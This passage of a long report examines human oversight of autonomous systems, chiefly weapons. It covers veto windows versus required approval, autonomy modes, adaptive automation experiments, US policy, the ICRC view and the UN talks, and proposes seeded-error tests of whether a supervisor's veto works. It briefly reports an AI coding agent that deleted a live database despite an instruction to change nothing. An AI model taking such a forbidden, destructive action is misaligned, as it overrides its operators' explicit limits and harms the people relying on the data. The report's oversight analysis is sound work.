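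The same committee approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it was not yet in force in early December.

### When waiting could be fatal

Inagaki doesn't think a person should always have the final say. In his example of an automatic descent after a loss of cabin pressure, proceeding is a sensible default because the thin air that makes the descent necessary can also leave the crew too confused to answer, or unconscious. An unnecessary descent is disruptive but usually survivable.

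Other machines don't wait for a veto. Inagaki describes a Japanese train-protection system that brakes automatically when a train is going too fast for its distance from a red signal. Another system on some twin-engine aircraft moves the rudder when one engine loses power and the aircraft starts to swing to one side. The pilots learn of the correction as it happens or afterwards. Both systems respond to something they can measure directly, and the correct response is nearly always the same.

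Missile defence is the hardest case because both waiting and acting can be fatal. Suppose that failing to stop a real missile would be 10 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. Under the rule above, the system should hold fire only if the chance that the target is a friendly aircraft is more than 91 per cent. *D* is only the additional harm caused by waiting, so if a second line of defence would stop nine missiles in ten, *D* is a tenth as large and the threshold falls to 50 per cent.

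In 2003, two of Patriot's 11 engagements (18 per cent) were against friendly aircraft. If a system that fired without an answer had the same record, holding fire would be better only if shooting down a friendly aircraft was more than 4.5 times as bad as leaving a missile alone. Eleven engagements are too few to give a reliable error rate, and people took part in some of those decisions. Still, the calculation shows why a commander under heavy missile attack might reasonably let the system fire, and why that choice would be much harder to defend when most of the aircraft overhead are friendly.

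### Giving permission in advance

When there is no time for a person to judge each action, people can decide beforehand what the machine may do. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes this for AI systems that write, defend and test software. An accountable person sets an "action envelope", the limits within which the machine may act at full speed. Actions inside it should be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate, and people check a sample of them later. The machine may not take an action outside the envelope without approval, even if the action can't wait.

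If an attacker is trying thousands of stolen passwords, the software may block the attacker's address immediately, as long as the block expires automatically. A customer blocked by mistake can get back in when the block ends. Changing the code that checks passwords needs a person's approval, because a mistake there could expose every account. Only a person may expand the set of actions the software can take without approval.

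Ghanem gives the example of an AI coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025 despite an instruction not to change anything. The company reversed the deletion by restoring the data from a snapshot, which limited the damage.

Reversibility is a useful test for software but much less useful for weapons, because nobody can undo a strike. Ghanem's detailed rule is looser than the general description of the envelope. When there is too little time for human review, it allows autonomous action if the action is reversible *or* an independent check can confirm that it is right. The second condition could permit an irreversible action such as firing an interceptor. Ghanem doesn't apply the framework to weapons, and writes that physical systems would need separate treatment.

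A military version would probably have to limit the type of target, the area, the period and the number of shots. For example, a commander might let a battery fire automatically at ballistic missiles for one hour in a corridor closed to friendly aircraft. The people setting these limits have hours to think instead of seconds, but they can't see the object the battery will fire at. If they get the limits wrong, the machine can quickly repeat the mistake. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were such a limit, and they were broad enough to include a British Tornado.

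Limits on single actions can also fail to prevent harm that builds up over several steps. Alhazmi's models could choose only from a fixed set of actions, and software checked each proposal before carrying it out. For most changes, it simulated the next six hours with and without the action. If a proposal failed the check, the model could revise it once. If the revision also failed, the default was to do nothing. The models prevented nearly all the shutdowns that the basic controls would have allowed, but a series of approved adjustments could still upset the liquid level in one of the vessels.

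The checks also used the simulator's exact data on the plant's state and the disturbance affecting it, which would not be available in a real plant. Limits on the total effect of several actions, such as a cap on how far the machine may move a setting in a day, would help with the build-up.

### An opponent who floods the supervisor

If the system holds its action until the supervisor answers, an opponent can disable a defence by sending decoys until the supervisor can't keep up, then attacking while the system waits. In the earlier queue model, doubling the load from two actions a minute to four raised the share of actions not judged in time from 22 to 61 per cent. At the higher load, a system that holds by default would leave most of its defensive actions waiting.

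Proceeding by default has the opposite weakness. In the same flood, 61 per cent of the actions would go ahead before the supervisor had finished judging them. An opponent could make the battery waste its interceptors on decoys, or create false tracks near friendly aircraft to draw the system's fire towards them. An opponent who knows which default the system uses can exploit either one.

Under Ghanem's criteria, the machine should have more freedom when delay helps the attacker, but less when the attacker can influence the information the machine acts on. A flood of decoys meets both conditions, so the criteria conflict. The best compromise is to let the machine take minor or reversible steps at once, such as jamming a signal or moving a ship, and to hold the few actions that could kill the wrong people until a human answers. If those actions can't wait either, a cap on the number of shots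 fired without a human answer would stop an opponent from exhausting the battery's ammunition, though a large real attack could then get through.

The system can also put the most urgent actions at the front of the queue, so that an earlier decoy doesn't delay the response to a missile seconds away. This depends on the machine's estimate of urgency, which the opponent will also try to manipulate.

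After a flood of requests, the supervisor faces a backlog of held actions, some of them out of date. A strike that was right ten minutes ago may be wrong now because the target has moved. UNECE's rules for cars address a smaller version of this problem. Even after the driver confirms a manoeuvre, the car may start it only if the reason for it still exists and the path is clear. A held strike needs the same check before the supervisor sees it again, and it should expire if nobody answers in time.

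## Should the machine's freedom to act vary with the situation?

The rule should differ between kinds of action, because a badly aimed camera does far less harm than a badly aimed missile. Changing the rule during a mission is harder to justify. It can relieve a busy supervisor, but the supervisor then has to remember which rule is in force, and some of the benefits found in experiments are hard to explain.

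An autonomy mode is a setting that determines which actions need approval, which the supervisor can only veto, and which the machine carries out alone.

### Sorting the actions

Miller lists seven grades of authority, from full freedom to act down to none, and lets the grade differ for each step of a task. On a mission to photograph a target, for example, a machine might need approval to take off, fly to the target without approval, and only recommend how to take the picture. Practical limits fix some grades in advance, since nobody can approve every small movement of the flight controls. Policy fixes others, so if standing orders require a person to approve every weapon release, no supervisor can authorize the machine to release weapons on its own.

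The remaining actions can be sorted by whether anyone can undo them, how much harm they would do if they were wrong, and how long the supervisor has to judge them. The table applies these criteria to an invented air mission.

| Action | If it is wrong | Time to judge it | Usual rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-routing | The drone can turn back, but loses fuel and time | Seconds to minutes | Runs alone and reports | Approval if the route leaves the agreed airspace |
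| Pointing a camera | The drone can point it back, but may miss something | Seconds | Runs alone | Veto if the camera would leave a target awaiting a strike |
| Arming | The drone can disarm, but has one safeguard fewer until it does | Minutes, if the strike is planned | Veto | Approval if friendly forces are near |
| Firing | Nobody can undo it, and people may die | Seconds to minutes | Approval, with the drone holding if nobody answers | No strike if the target information is out of date |

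A drone's freedom to move its camera has to depend on what else the drone is doing. Moving the camera does little harm by itself, but while a strike is pending, it may take away the picture the supervisor needs to judge the strike.

A veto suits actions that could do moderate harm, and only when the supervisor has enough usable time to judge them. Otherwise, designers have to require approval or set limits in advance.

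Letting minor actions run without review also gives the supervisor more time for serious ones. In the earlier queue model, a supervisor facing four actions a minute failed to judge 61 per cent of them in time. If three of the four were re-routings and camera movements that ran without review, the supervisor would face one action a minute and fail to judge 14 per cent in time.

### Linked tasks under different rules

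A system with several rules is harder to keep track of. The US Air Force Research Laboratory studied this with a simulator that has separate levels of automation for allocating tasks, planning routes, analysing images and controlling weapons. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) describes the simulator's design. People worked faster when allocation and routing had similar levels of automation, and they made mode errors when the levels differed.

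Ruff and Calhoun warn that frequent fine adjustments to the level of automation could cancel the benefit of automating. They don't know how large a difference between levels has to be before it causes trouble. It is also unclear what would make two levels equal for tasks as different as allocating targets and planning routes.

The experiments are only indirect evidence about vetoes and approvals, but arming leads to firing just as allocation leads to routing. A supervisor who lets the drone arm by saying nothing may expect silence to permit firing too. Under the rules in the table, that mistake only delays a strike. If arming needed approval and firing did not, a supervisor might wait for a request while the drone counted down to fire. When linked steps have different rules, the more harmful step should have the stricter rule. Designers could also require approval for both steps, but the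 supervisor would then have to answer one more request per target.

In another result from the same programme, participants became complacent when routing was highly automated and missed a routing error that followed a series of correct routes. The router's reliability mattered less when people did more of the work themselves. A designer who lets re-routing run alone shouldn't count on the supervisor to spot a bad route.

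### Should the person or the system change the mode?

Researchers call automation adaptable if the person changes its level, and adaptive if the system does. An adaptive system needs a trigger. *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US nuclear regulator (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), lists several, including falling performance, heart or brain signals that suggest overload, and events such as an equipment failure.

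A supervisor who has to change the mode gets an extra job, probably when they are already busy, but a system that changes it for them may take them by surprise.

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) compared fixed and adaptive automation. Sixteen people ran five-minute missions with a simulated drone and a ground vehicle. They identified targets, dealt with obstacles in the vehicle's path, answered radio calls and watched a map for symbols that moved. In the fixed condition, software always took over identifying the targets halfway through the mission, while in the adaptive condition it did so only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the map changes.

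| Measure | No software aid | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, from 1 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Results were significantly better in the adaptive condition than in the fixed one for map changes and workload, but not for the questions. Yet nearly everyone got the same help in both conditions. The software took over in all but 4 of the 64 adaptive missions, and in the busier missions it did so for every participant, at the same point as in the fixed condition. Adaptation can therefore hardly explain the better results, and chance or some unnoticed difference between the missions seems more likely. The comparison with having no software is sounder, and suggests that taking one task off people helps them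 notice more elsewhere.

The Air Force researchers had found that people performed better when the level of automation followed their performance, but they recognized that any change of level might have made people more alert. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) tested this with 24 people in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*. The level followed performance for one group and changed as time passed for the other. The groups did not differ significantly, although the level changed more often in the group where it followed performance. The experiment does not support the idea that timing the changes to performance helps, though with so few people it could have missed a moderate benefit.

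Ruff and Calhoun also describe a direct comparison of adaptable and adaptive automation. When participants set the level of automation for image analysis themselves, they were slightly better at a separate task of spotting changes but slightly slower at analysing the images. Choosing the level may have kept them alert but slowed them down.

The same experiment found that highly extraverted people tended to choose the top level, at which they had to respond only to veto the machine's recommendation. Less extraverted people chose a level that required their consent. This difference may be harmless for sorting pictures, but it is a good reason not to let each supervisor choose the level for weapons, because treating silence as consent is no safer when the supervisor is extraverted.

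As a compromise, the system can propose a change of mode and let the person accept or refuse it. Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, a master's thesis at North Carolina State University, had 40 novices do a simulated air traffic control task while monitoring a gauge. The computer treated poor performance on the gauge task as a sign of overload. In one trial it responded by suggesting a change in the automation of the traffic task, and in another it imposed the change.

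While the automation was on, people controlled traffic significantly better if the computer had suggested turning it on. Clamann had expected that having to accept suggestions would hurt performance when the automation helped with analysis or decisions, but found no evidence of this. The arrangement amounts to management by consent, applied to the switch between modes. For example, a drone's computer might display the prompt "Let me handle all routes for the next five minutes?"

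O'Hara and Higgins note that most research on adaptive automation has used students with little training and simplified versions of real jobs. Professionals know their systems better and may need less help deciding when to change mode. They may also have firmer habits about what silence means.

### Plays agreed in advance

A supervisor can choose a play, a plan defined beforehand and shared by people and machine, instead of setting a level for each task. The idea comes from team sports. In Miller's example, the supervisor calls "Overfly target", and the machine finds an aircraft, plans the route and collects the pictures within any limits the supervisor has set.

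People sometimes invent something similar when they are overloaded. In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007), 23 people guided three simulated robots to a series of goals. When the surroundings were complex and the robots needed a lot of steering, people spread the robots out, sent whichever was nearest to a goal and ignored distant goals, instead of attending to each robot in turn as the researchers had expected. They finished sooner than a model of one-at-a-time control had predicted.

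The Air Force laboratory built a prototype that let an operator move between flying by hand and calling a play aloud. Nineteen drone operators thought the approach was promising. Porat and colleagues report that users of this interface wanted even more flexibility, including several modes of control within one task. These are opinions about a prototype, so they don't show that plays help people stop wrong actions.

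Plays appeal to a supervisor with a veto mainly because one name can set a rule for each action. Under a play called "Photograph", the drone could re-route and point its camera on its own, but could not arm a weapon. Under "Strike", it could arm a weapon unless the supervisor objected, and would need approval to fire. The supervisor has to remember only which play is running, and the people who write the plays have days to debate the rules.

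A play can also become outdated. If friendly troops move into the area, a strike plan agreed that morning may be wrong. Each play should therefore list the events that suspend it, and the drone should hold when one of them occurs.

### Not knowing which mode is on

In 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 believed the automatic throttle was controlling their speed as they came in to land at San Francisco. But it was in a "hold" mode, and neither the pilots nor the automation was controlling the speed. The aircraft hit a seawall and three passengers died. O'Hara and Higgins use the crash as an example of mode confusion, and cite research showing that people monitor mode changes poorly and often don't know one has happened. The officer whose order led to the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003 may have made the same kind of mistake.

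A small "AUTO" label in the corner of a screen is a weak remedy. It is better for the announcement of each action to state what silence will do:

- "Arms in 20 seconds unless you cancel."
- "Will not fire unless you approve."

The system should also announce a change of mode with a sound as well as text. Indirect evidence for this comes from an experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, in which sixteen people guided a robot through a maze while doing arithmetic. The robot sometimes got stuck. Without an alert, people took longer to deal with a stopped robot if it could follow a path by itself than if they were steering it. An alarm and a flashing icon removed the difference. The alert was for a stopped robot rather than a change of mode, but the problem was similar, because people had turned to other work and missed a change in what the machine was doing.

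A short announcement can state what will happen without arguing for the action. Adding a long explanation to each announcement may not help. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) notes that showing people more about how automation works typically makes them use it more accurately, but can also make them more inclined to agree with it.

Keeping the number of modes small should help too, though nobody has established how many are too many.

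### More autonomy at the wrong moment

An adaptive system that responds to workload gives the machine more freedom when the supervisor is busiest. But the supervisor may be busy because targets are moving, orders are changing and equipment is failing, which also make the machine more likely to be wrong. In the MIT experiment, seven of the eight wrong firings came in the busy missions.

The earlier example of approval and veto shows how the two effects combine. There, 8 of every 100 wrong actions went ahead under management by consent and 28 under management by exception. Suppose 1 per cent of actions are wrong in calm conditions and 5 per cent in busy ones.

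| Conditions and rule | Wrong actions per 1,000 | Wrong actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, approval | 10 | 0.8 |
| Busy, approval | 50 | 4 |
| Busy, veto | 50 | 14 |

Busy conditions alone raise the number of wrong actions that go ahead from 0.8 to 4, and relaxing the rule raises it to 14. The true figure would probably be higher, because the example assumes that a busy supervisor notices as many announcements as a calm one.

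The remedy is to relieve the supervisor of other work without changing the rule for firing. The 2009 experiment supports reducing the workload, since people noticed far more on the map once software was identifying the targets. The system can also adapt its display without making decisions or needing extra authority. Lim, Choi and Yang (2019), in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, had 30 people run reconnaissance and strike missions with six simulated aircraft. One version of the display turned red when little time was left, and used the person's gaze to help suggest which aircraft to deal with next. People completed 97.3 per cent of their tasks with it and 95.4 per cent without it, a small gain.

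Some systems reduce the machine's freedom when something goes wrong. In General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, the system that automates normal operations returns to manual control if it detects an abnormal condition, such as an emergency shutdown. It can never change a safety-related system itself and must prompt the operators to do so. This is a design choice, not an experimental result. Returning to manual control can also give people a great deal of work at a bad moment, as happened when the autopilot disconnected on Air France Flight 447. A drone that can circle safely can instead keep flying itself and hold its fire until someone responds.

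In one study that O'Hara and Higgins review, switching between levels of automation hurt performance when people were already busy, possibly because it distracted them. O'Hara and Higgins also warn that a measure such as heart rate can cross a threshold repeatedly, changing the mode each time. A short delay before each switch would let the system check that the overload is lasting. The supervisor could change the mode before a predictable busy period, such as when several drones will reach their targets together.

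### A temporary mode that becomes permanent

The Air Force researchers saw this happen in their first adaptive system, which changed the level of automation for analysing images according to performance on five types of task. The level went up more often than it came down. People performed better at a high level of automation because it helped them, and this made it harder to meet the test for returning to a lower level.

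For the next experiment, the researchers made it easier to move down a level than up. According to Ruff and Calhoun, this helped keep people at lower levels, and people using the new version still analysed images faster and more accurately than those whose level never changed. This is fairly direct evidence that the remedy works, at least for a task with no weapons.

People get worse at handling a fault if the machine usually handles it for them. In a 2001 experiment that O'Hara and Higgins describe, a computer helped students deal with faults in a simulated environmental control system. At the highest level of automation, it carried out its own repair unless the student overrode it within 45 seconds. In the tenth of trials where the computer gave no help, students' performance suffered at both the highest level and the middle one, where the computer only recommended a repair. Performance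 was more consistent among students who had received only guidance on how to find faults. The timed veto was therefore not the only cause. Having a ready-made answer may have been enough to change how students looked for information.

Regular practice can counter this. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, non-professionals in a flight simulator relied on automation to monitor the engines, but some had to take over the monitoring from time to time. After a spell of manual monitoring, this group was about 66 per cent better at detecting automation failures. O'Hara and Higgins found no other direct test of whether changing the level of automation helps people catch such failures.

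A drone that normally re-routes itself could ask for approval for a few minutes every hour. Any mode that gives the drone more freedom should also expire. If a supervisor lets it arm without approval for ten minutes, the approval requirement should then return automatically unless the supervisor renews the permission. Supervisors can start renewing out of habit, so someone else should review how often they do it.

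### How people supervise software agents

Users of AI agents that write software make a similar move from approval to intervention as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of its programming agent, Claude Code, found that new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of the agent's turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users.

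Experienced users therefore seem to stop checking every step and instead intervene when something looks wrong, which is management by exception without a fixed veto window. The extra interruptions suggest that they haven't simply stopped paying attention. But someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so we would expect some increase in interruptions once users stop approving each step. The figures also don't show how many wrong actions users missed, and people who disliked the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session.

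Supervisors of weapons will probably also drift away from approving every step, because repeatedly approving a machine that is usually right is tedious. But the conditions that make this drift tolerable in programming mostly don't apply to weapons. A programmer can test the agent's work, restore an earlier version and take an hour to judge a change. Mistakes often show up quickly, which teaches the programmer when to step in. A supervisor of strikes may have seconds to decide, may not learn of a mistake for weeks, and can't reverse it. Experience with software agents therefore reasonably supports letting a drone choose its own routes and camera angles, but not letting it fire unless someone objects.

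## When does a timed veto count as human control, and how can that be tested?

A timed veto gives a person control only if they would cancel a wrong action and let a right one go ahead. Testers can measure this by planting errors in a test, but they can't infer it from the length of the countdown or the supervisor's formal authority. Governments and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about how much human control weapons need, but no international rule sets a minimum veto window or a minimum share of errors that a supervisor must catch.

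### The case against a timed veto

Noel Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts that campaigns for limits on military robots. Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapts the older scales of automation to attacks:

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack | Ideal |
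| 2 | The program lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person has the time and attention to deliberate |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a person must approve | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | The program selects a target and attacks | Unacceptable |

Sharkey draws on psychology's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Automatic thinking is fine for riding a bicycle, but people who rely on it jump to conclusions, suppress doubt and ignore missing evidence. For example, a supervisor may mistake a man firing a rifle for a fighter when he is shooting at a wolf that is hunting his goats. A supervisor with a few seconds to object has little time for anything but automatic thinking, and will tend to accept the computer's proposal.

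Sharkey also makes a legal objection, which applies however long the veto window is. The law of war contains presumptions that protect civilians. For example, attackers who doubt whether a house or a school is serving a military purpose must presume that it is not. Under management by exception, a supervisor who is in doubt and says nothing lets the attack go ahead.

A system that doesn't fire unless someone responds would meet the legal objection, but Sharkey also rejects that design, which is level 3. His deeper objection is to a computer presenting a person with a single target. His evidence is the Tomahawk experiment described earlier, which wasn't conclusive. For level 4 he cites the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, but the public record doesn't establish that either crew simply failed to use a timed veto. His case is strong against short veto windows but weaker against a window of several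 minutes with good evidence on the screen, which his sources did not test.

### What US policy allows

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and it doesn't say how much time or information an appropriate level of judgement requires.

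The directive calls a weapon "operator-supervised" if a person can step in and stop it before it does unacceptable damage. Such a weapon still counts as autonomous, and most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts supervised weapons from this review if they defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against very fast or numerous attacks, or if they protect drones in the field. Exempt weapons may select only equipment as targets, not people. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles can therefore skip the review if the crew can stop it, but a drone that hunts for enemy vehicles can't, even if its supervisor has the same kind of veto.

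The directive also calls for realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, and for controls that trained operators can readily understand. It does not specify what share of wrong attacks the operator must be able to stop.

There is pressure to change these definitions as the Pentagon puts more AI into weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for updating them. According to Keating, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command around the start of October to oversee the use of drones and AI. A new command does not by itself change what a supervisor must be able to do.

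### The Red Cross view

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, treats a veto as one safeguard among several. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The paper classes ship defences whose operators can cancel an attack as autonomous weapons, so a veto doesn't exclude a weapon from the definition.

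According to the paper, operators already supervise almost all these autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. Armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians. The ICRC wants a treaty that would require armed forces to keep to these practices, limit the area, duration and number of attacks, and ban autonomous weapons that target people. It also wants a person to be able to supervise the weapon and intervene in time, "to the maximum extent feasible". Under these proposals, autonomous weapons that target people would be banned however long a supervisor had to veto an attack.

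The ICRC bases the need for timely intervention on existing law, under which attackers must do everything feasible to cancel an attack if the target turns out not to be military. The ICRC does not accept a weapon's speed as an excuse for failing to stop it. Suppose a commander can send either a munition that strikes as soon as it detects a matching target or a drone that can circle for two minutes first. If those two minutes would let someone notice civilians and call off the strike, the commander may have a legal duty to send the drone.

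### The argument from speed

Some defences have to act in less than two minutes. If a ship detects an incoming missile 12 kilometres away, travelling at 600 metres a second, and has to fire before it comes within 3 kilometres, the crew has 15 seconds to decide. In the earlier illustrative calculation, only 21 per cent of judgements finished within that time, so a crew that had to approve every shot would often answer too late.

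This is a good reason to let the machine fire, but it doesn't show that the crew controls each shot. The crew controls the machine mostly by setting its limits beforehand. The cancel button is still worth having, since stopping one wrong shot in five is better than stopping none, but nobody should rely on it to keep friendly aircraft safe.

The argument also depends on the target. An incoming missile will hit the ship if the crew hesitates, but a supervisor usually has time to look again at a parked lorry. The US exemption and current practice as the ICRC describes it both centre on defence against equipment such as missiles, so the two positions are closer than the public debate suggests. At the other extreme, the United States and China agreed in 2024 that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

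### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty's group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting the elements of a possible agreement.

The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States were to limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks, run realistic simulations, and reduce automation bias as far as possible. The draft set no minimum time for a veto. It called for weapons that someone could deactivate in a timely manner "and/or" that could destroy or disable themselves, so a state could have met that provision without giving a supervisor any chance to intervene.

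The group adopted its final report by consensus in early September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) welcomes the report's statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But it says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, and that the text lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Weeks earlier, ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called realistic testing and adequate predictability essential to meaningful human control.

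Governments that agree on the phrase "human control" still disagree about what it requires. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September preparatory meeting, Russia says that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey says that the wording should not be read as requiring constant direct human control over a weapon. In its reply to the report, Austria worried that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing.

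ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries at the November review conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states had supported negotiating a binding agreement, but the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Three days after the conference, Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (*ICRC president*, 2026).

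Armed forces will therefore keep deciding for themselves what counts as control, probably until at least 2028, but they can already test whether their supervisors have it.

### A test for a real veto

Campaigners and diplomats often use the phrase "meaningful human control", which the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) note that it still has no agreed definition. They describe a philosophical account by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven that requires the decision process to respond to reasons for and against an action. Liu and Xu add that human choices must actually shape the outcome.

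A veto meets both conditions only if the outcome depends on whether the action was right. To test this, an experimenter can prepare two versions of the same event. In the first, a drone is about to strike an enemy lorry in an empty field. The second is identical except for a message reporting friendly troops beside the lorry. A supervisor who allows the first strike and cancels the second is responding to the reason to cancel. A supervisor who allows both or cancels both is not. Supervisors should see the two versions weeks apart, or different supervisors should see each one, so that nobody recognises the pair.

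As before, let *h* be the share of wrong actions that the supervisor vetoes and *f* the share of right ones. Then

responsiveness = *h* − *f*

A perfect supervisor scores 1. A supervisor who vetoes 30 per cent of actions at random scores 0, and so does one who never vetoes anything. The supervisor in the earlier example, who vetoed 80 per cent of wrong actions and 5 per cent of right ones, scores 0.75.

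A score clearly above zero shows that the veto has some effect, but the effect may still be too small. If 100 of a drone's 10,000 actions are wrong, a supervisor who catches 80 per cent of the errors still lets 20 through. Twenty errors may be acceptable if the drone is taking photographs, but intolerable if it is carrying out strikes. The organisation should set pass marks for *h* and *f* before the test, because afterwards it will be tempted to fit them to the result.

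The score measures the whole arrangement, including the display, the veto window and the supervisor's other work. Even an excellent supervisor will fail if the window is too short.

A supervisor's veto decisions are hard to judge when the right answer is in dispute. Even with unlimited time, lawyers may disagree about whether a strike would harm too many civilians for the military gain. Testers can start with clear mistakes, such as a strike on a withdrawn target. For disputed cases, they can compare the supervisor's answers with those of a panel that has had hours to study the same evidence.

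### Why counting vetoes is not enough

An organisation might cite a low veto rate as evidence that its machine works well and its supervisors trust it appropriately. The table shows three invented systems, each with 10 vetoes in 1,000 actions.

| System | Wrong actions | Wrong actions vetoed | Right actions vetoed | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good machine, careful supervisor | 5 | 4 | 6 | 80% |
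| Poor machine, inattentive supervisor | 50 | 5 | 5 | 10% |
| Poor machine, supervisor who vetoes at random | 50 | 0.5 on average | 9.5 on average | 1% |

All three systems have a veto rate of 1 per cent, but one wrong action goes ahead in the first, 45 in the second and about 49 in the third. A higher veto rate would be no more informative, since it could come from a worse machine, a more careful supervisor or a more nervous one. To tell these apart, testers have to know which actions were wrong, which they can do by seeding errors themselves.

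### What to measure

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on seeded errors | How often the supervisor stops a wrong action | A supervisor who cancels everything scores 100% |
| Needless-veto rate | How often the supervisor stops a right action | A supervisor who never cancels scores a perfect 0% |
| Decision times | How close judgements come to the deadline | An average hides slow answers and leaves out people who never answered |
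| Evidence opened before the deadline | Whether the supervisor looked at what could show the action was wrong | People can open a message without taking it in |
| Results at peak load | Whether the veto survives the busiest work the system allows | Good results on ordinary days can hide a collapse |

These measures are more useful in combination. If a supervisor misses an error without opening the message that revealed it, a better display or a longer window might help. If they opened the message and still let the strike go ahead, the cause is more likely to be trust in the machine or poor training. A correct veto from someone who had not opened any evidence is suspicious. It may be a lucky guess, or the supervisor may have recognized the seeded error from a flaw in the test, such as software that drew its box slightly differently.

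Testers should record a supervisor's silence separately from approval. If the system has no approve button, they can track the supervisor's eyes and mouse, or ask the supervisor about a sample of announcements right after the deadline. Asking too often would interrupt the work they are trying to measure.

The peak-load test should include all the supervisor's other work and several announcements at once. A long, quiet shift needs a separate test because attention can fail then for different reasons.

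The measures cover most of Sharkey's conditions for human control, which include awareness of the target area, the ability to notice changes since the attack was planned, enough time to deliberate and a means of stopping the attack quickly. He also requires "active cognitive participation", which nobody can observe directly. Supervisors are probably participating in this way if they open the right evidence and then reach the right answer in cases that differ by a single fact.

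### Why 59 seeded errors?

A few successes prove little. Suppose a supervisor misses 5 per cent of wrong actions, so that the chance of catching any one of them is 0.95. If each error is a separate test of the supervisor, the chance of catching *n* in a row is

0.95^*n*

A supervisor who misses one error in 20 on average has a 36 per cent chance of catching every error in a test that contains 20. That chance falls to 5.1 per cent with 58 errors and 4.8 per cent with 59. A supervisor whose true miss rate was 5 per cent or higher would catch all 59 less than one time in 20, so a perfect score on 59 errors shows with 95 per cent confidence that the supervisor misses fewer than 5 per cent.

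If the supervisor catches every seeded error, 29 errors are enough to show a miss rate below 10 per cent, but 299 are needed to show a rate below 1 per cent.

The MIT experiment fell far short of these numbers. The exception group missed roughly 2 vetoes in 15, so its true miss rate could be as high as 36 per cent.

A perfect score is a harsh requirement, however. Someone who misses only 2 per cent of wrong actions meets the standard, but has just a 30 per cent chance of catching all 59. A longer test can allow a few misses and still give the same confidence:

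| Misses allowed | Seeded errors needed | Chance that a supervisor who misses 2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 63% |

Testers have to choose the length in advance. If they keep adding errors until the supervisor passes, the 95 per cent confidence disappears.

The errors also have to differ, because 59 versions of the same withdrawn target mostly test whether the supervisor has learned to spot that one error. If a team shares the 59 errors, the result describes the team's average. Suppose one supervisor in 20 misses half of all wrong actions and the others miss none. The average miss rate is 2.5 per cent, and a test that gives 59 randomly chosen supervisors one error each has a 22 per cent chance of a perfect score, even though some of those supervisors are unsafe.

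The main drawback of this test is how long it takes. If one action in 100 is a seeded error and the drone announces one action a minute, reaching 59 seeded errors takes about 98 hours. Seeding one action in ten cuts this to about 10 hours, but people find a larger share of errors when errors are common, so the shorter test would overestimate the supervisor's performance. A sensible compromise is to use frequent errors to compare displays and veto windows, then confirm the final design with rare ones.

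### Shortening the window step by step

The same method can show how long a veto window has to be. Testers start with a window that everyone finds ample, perhaps 60 seconds, and measure the catch rate and the needless-veto rate. They repeat this with shorter windows until the catch rate falls sharply. Different supervisors should be given the windows in different orders, because otherwise practice or tiredness could look like an effect of the time limit. The countdown should be visible, as it would be in real use.

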